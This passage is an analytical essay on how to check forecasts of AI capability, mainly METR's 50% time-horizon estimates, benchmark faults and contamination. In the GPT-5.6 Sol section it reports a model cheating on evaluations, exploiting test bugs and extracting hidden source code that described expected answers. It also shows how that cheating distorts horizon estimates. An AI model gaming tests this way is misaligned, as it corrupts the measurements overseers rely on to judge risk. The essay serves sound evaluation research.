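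METR publishes the best-known forecasts of this type, or at least the data behind them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in a human expert's working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

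METR has run this kind of check on one of its own claims. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. It revisited that claim when OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the new model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), which was on trend, and judged the model a low-risk step. The claim held up, though METR had been vague about what would have counted as a failure.

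Some forecasts have been too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, and extrapolations of METR's chart both greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. He finds that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either predicted.

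METR's later results fit part of this criticism. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new tests of skills relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

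Forecasts of test performance can therefore be too low while forecasts of useful work, made from the same data, are too high. Naam's evidence is stronger against forecasts of useful work than against an upper bound. Employees' everyday use of a model may not show the best it can do, so a bound well above that level may still be correct.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often later results exceed the bounds, because they were not drawn from a complete list of forecasts, and large misses attract more attention than forecasts that came true.

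### Faults in the test

A faulty test can also put a result on the wrong side of a bound. Some faults make models look less capable than they are. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer might score only about 84%. If scores leveled off there, an estimator could wrongly conclude that the models had reached their limit.

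The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination has the opposite effect. Before recording that a result exceeded a bound, the estimator should check whether the result holds on new problems. If it doesn't, the bound on the test score was still wrong, but a bound on real ability may be correct.

A test can also be too easy for the system. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

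The upper end moves so far because it depends on how quickly success falls on tasks longer than any in the suite. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 75% of them, which is 1.1 in log-odds. If the log-odds fall by 1 each time task length doubles, the 50% horizon is 34 hours. If they fall by 0.5, it is 73 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Newsroom America, its November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

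Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR agrees that these times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. If every time is too long by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected, but a bound stated in hours is wrong by that factor.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

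In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of its 50% horizon from the same runs:

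| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is about a year and a half of progress at the pace in METR's original chart, one doubling every four months. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

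Each rule depends on an assumption about what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes Sol could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. This is safe for a lower bound but can make an upper bound too low. Counting the run as a success assumes that it could have, and gives a figure far outside the range the suite can measure. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. It would be better to repair the tasks and rerun them, perhaps with clearer instructions, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

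Whether to count an answer the system took from hidden files also depends on the harm. Such an answer is no evidence of skill at honest software work, but the estimator should count it if the claim concerns hacking, because finding a way into hidden files is an example of that ability.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It is reasonable to use indirect evidence when a direct test fails, but some of this evidence came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication.

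Suppose an estimator had claimed in advance that Sol's 50% horizon would not exceed 24 hours. The claim is true if cheating runs count as failures and false under either of the other rules. Unless the estimator had chosen a rule beforehand, nobody could say whether to record the bound as exceeded.
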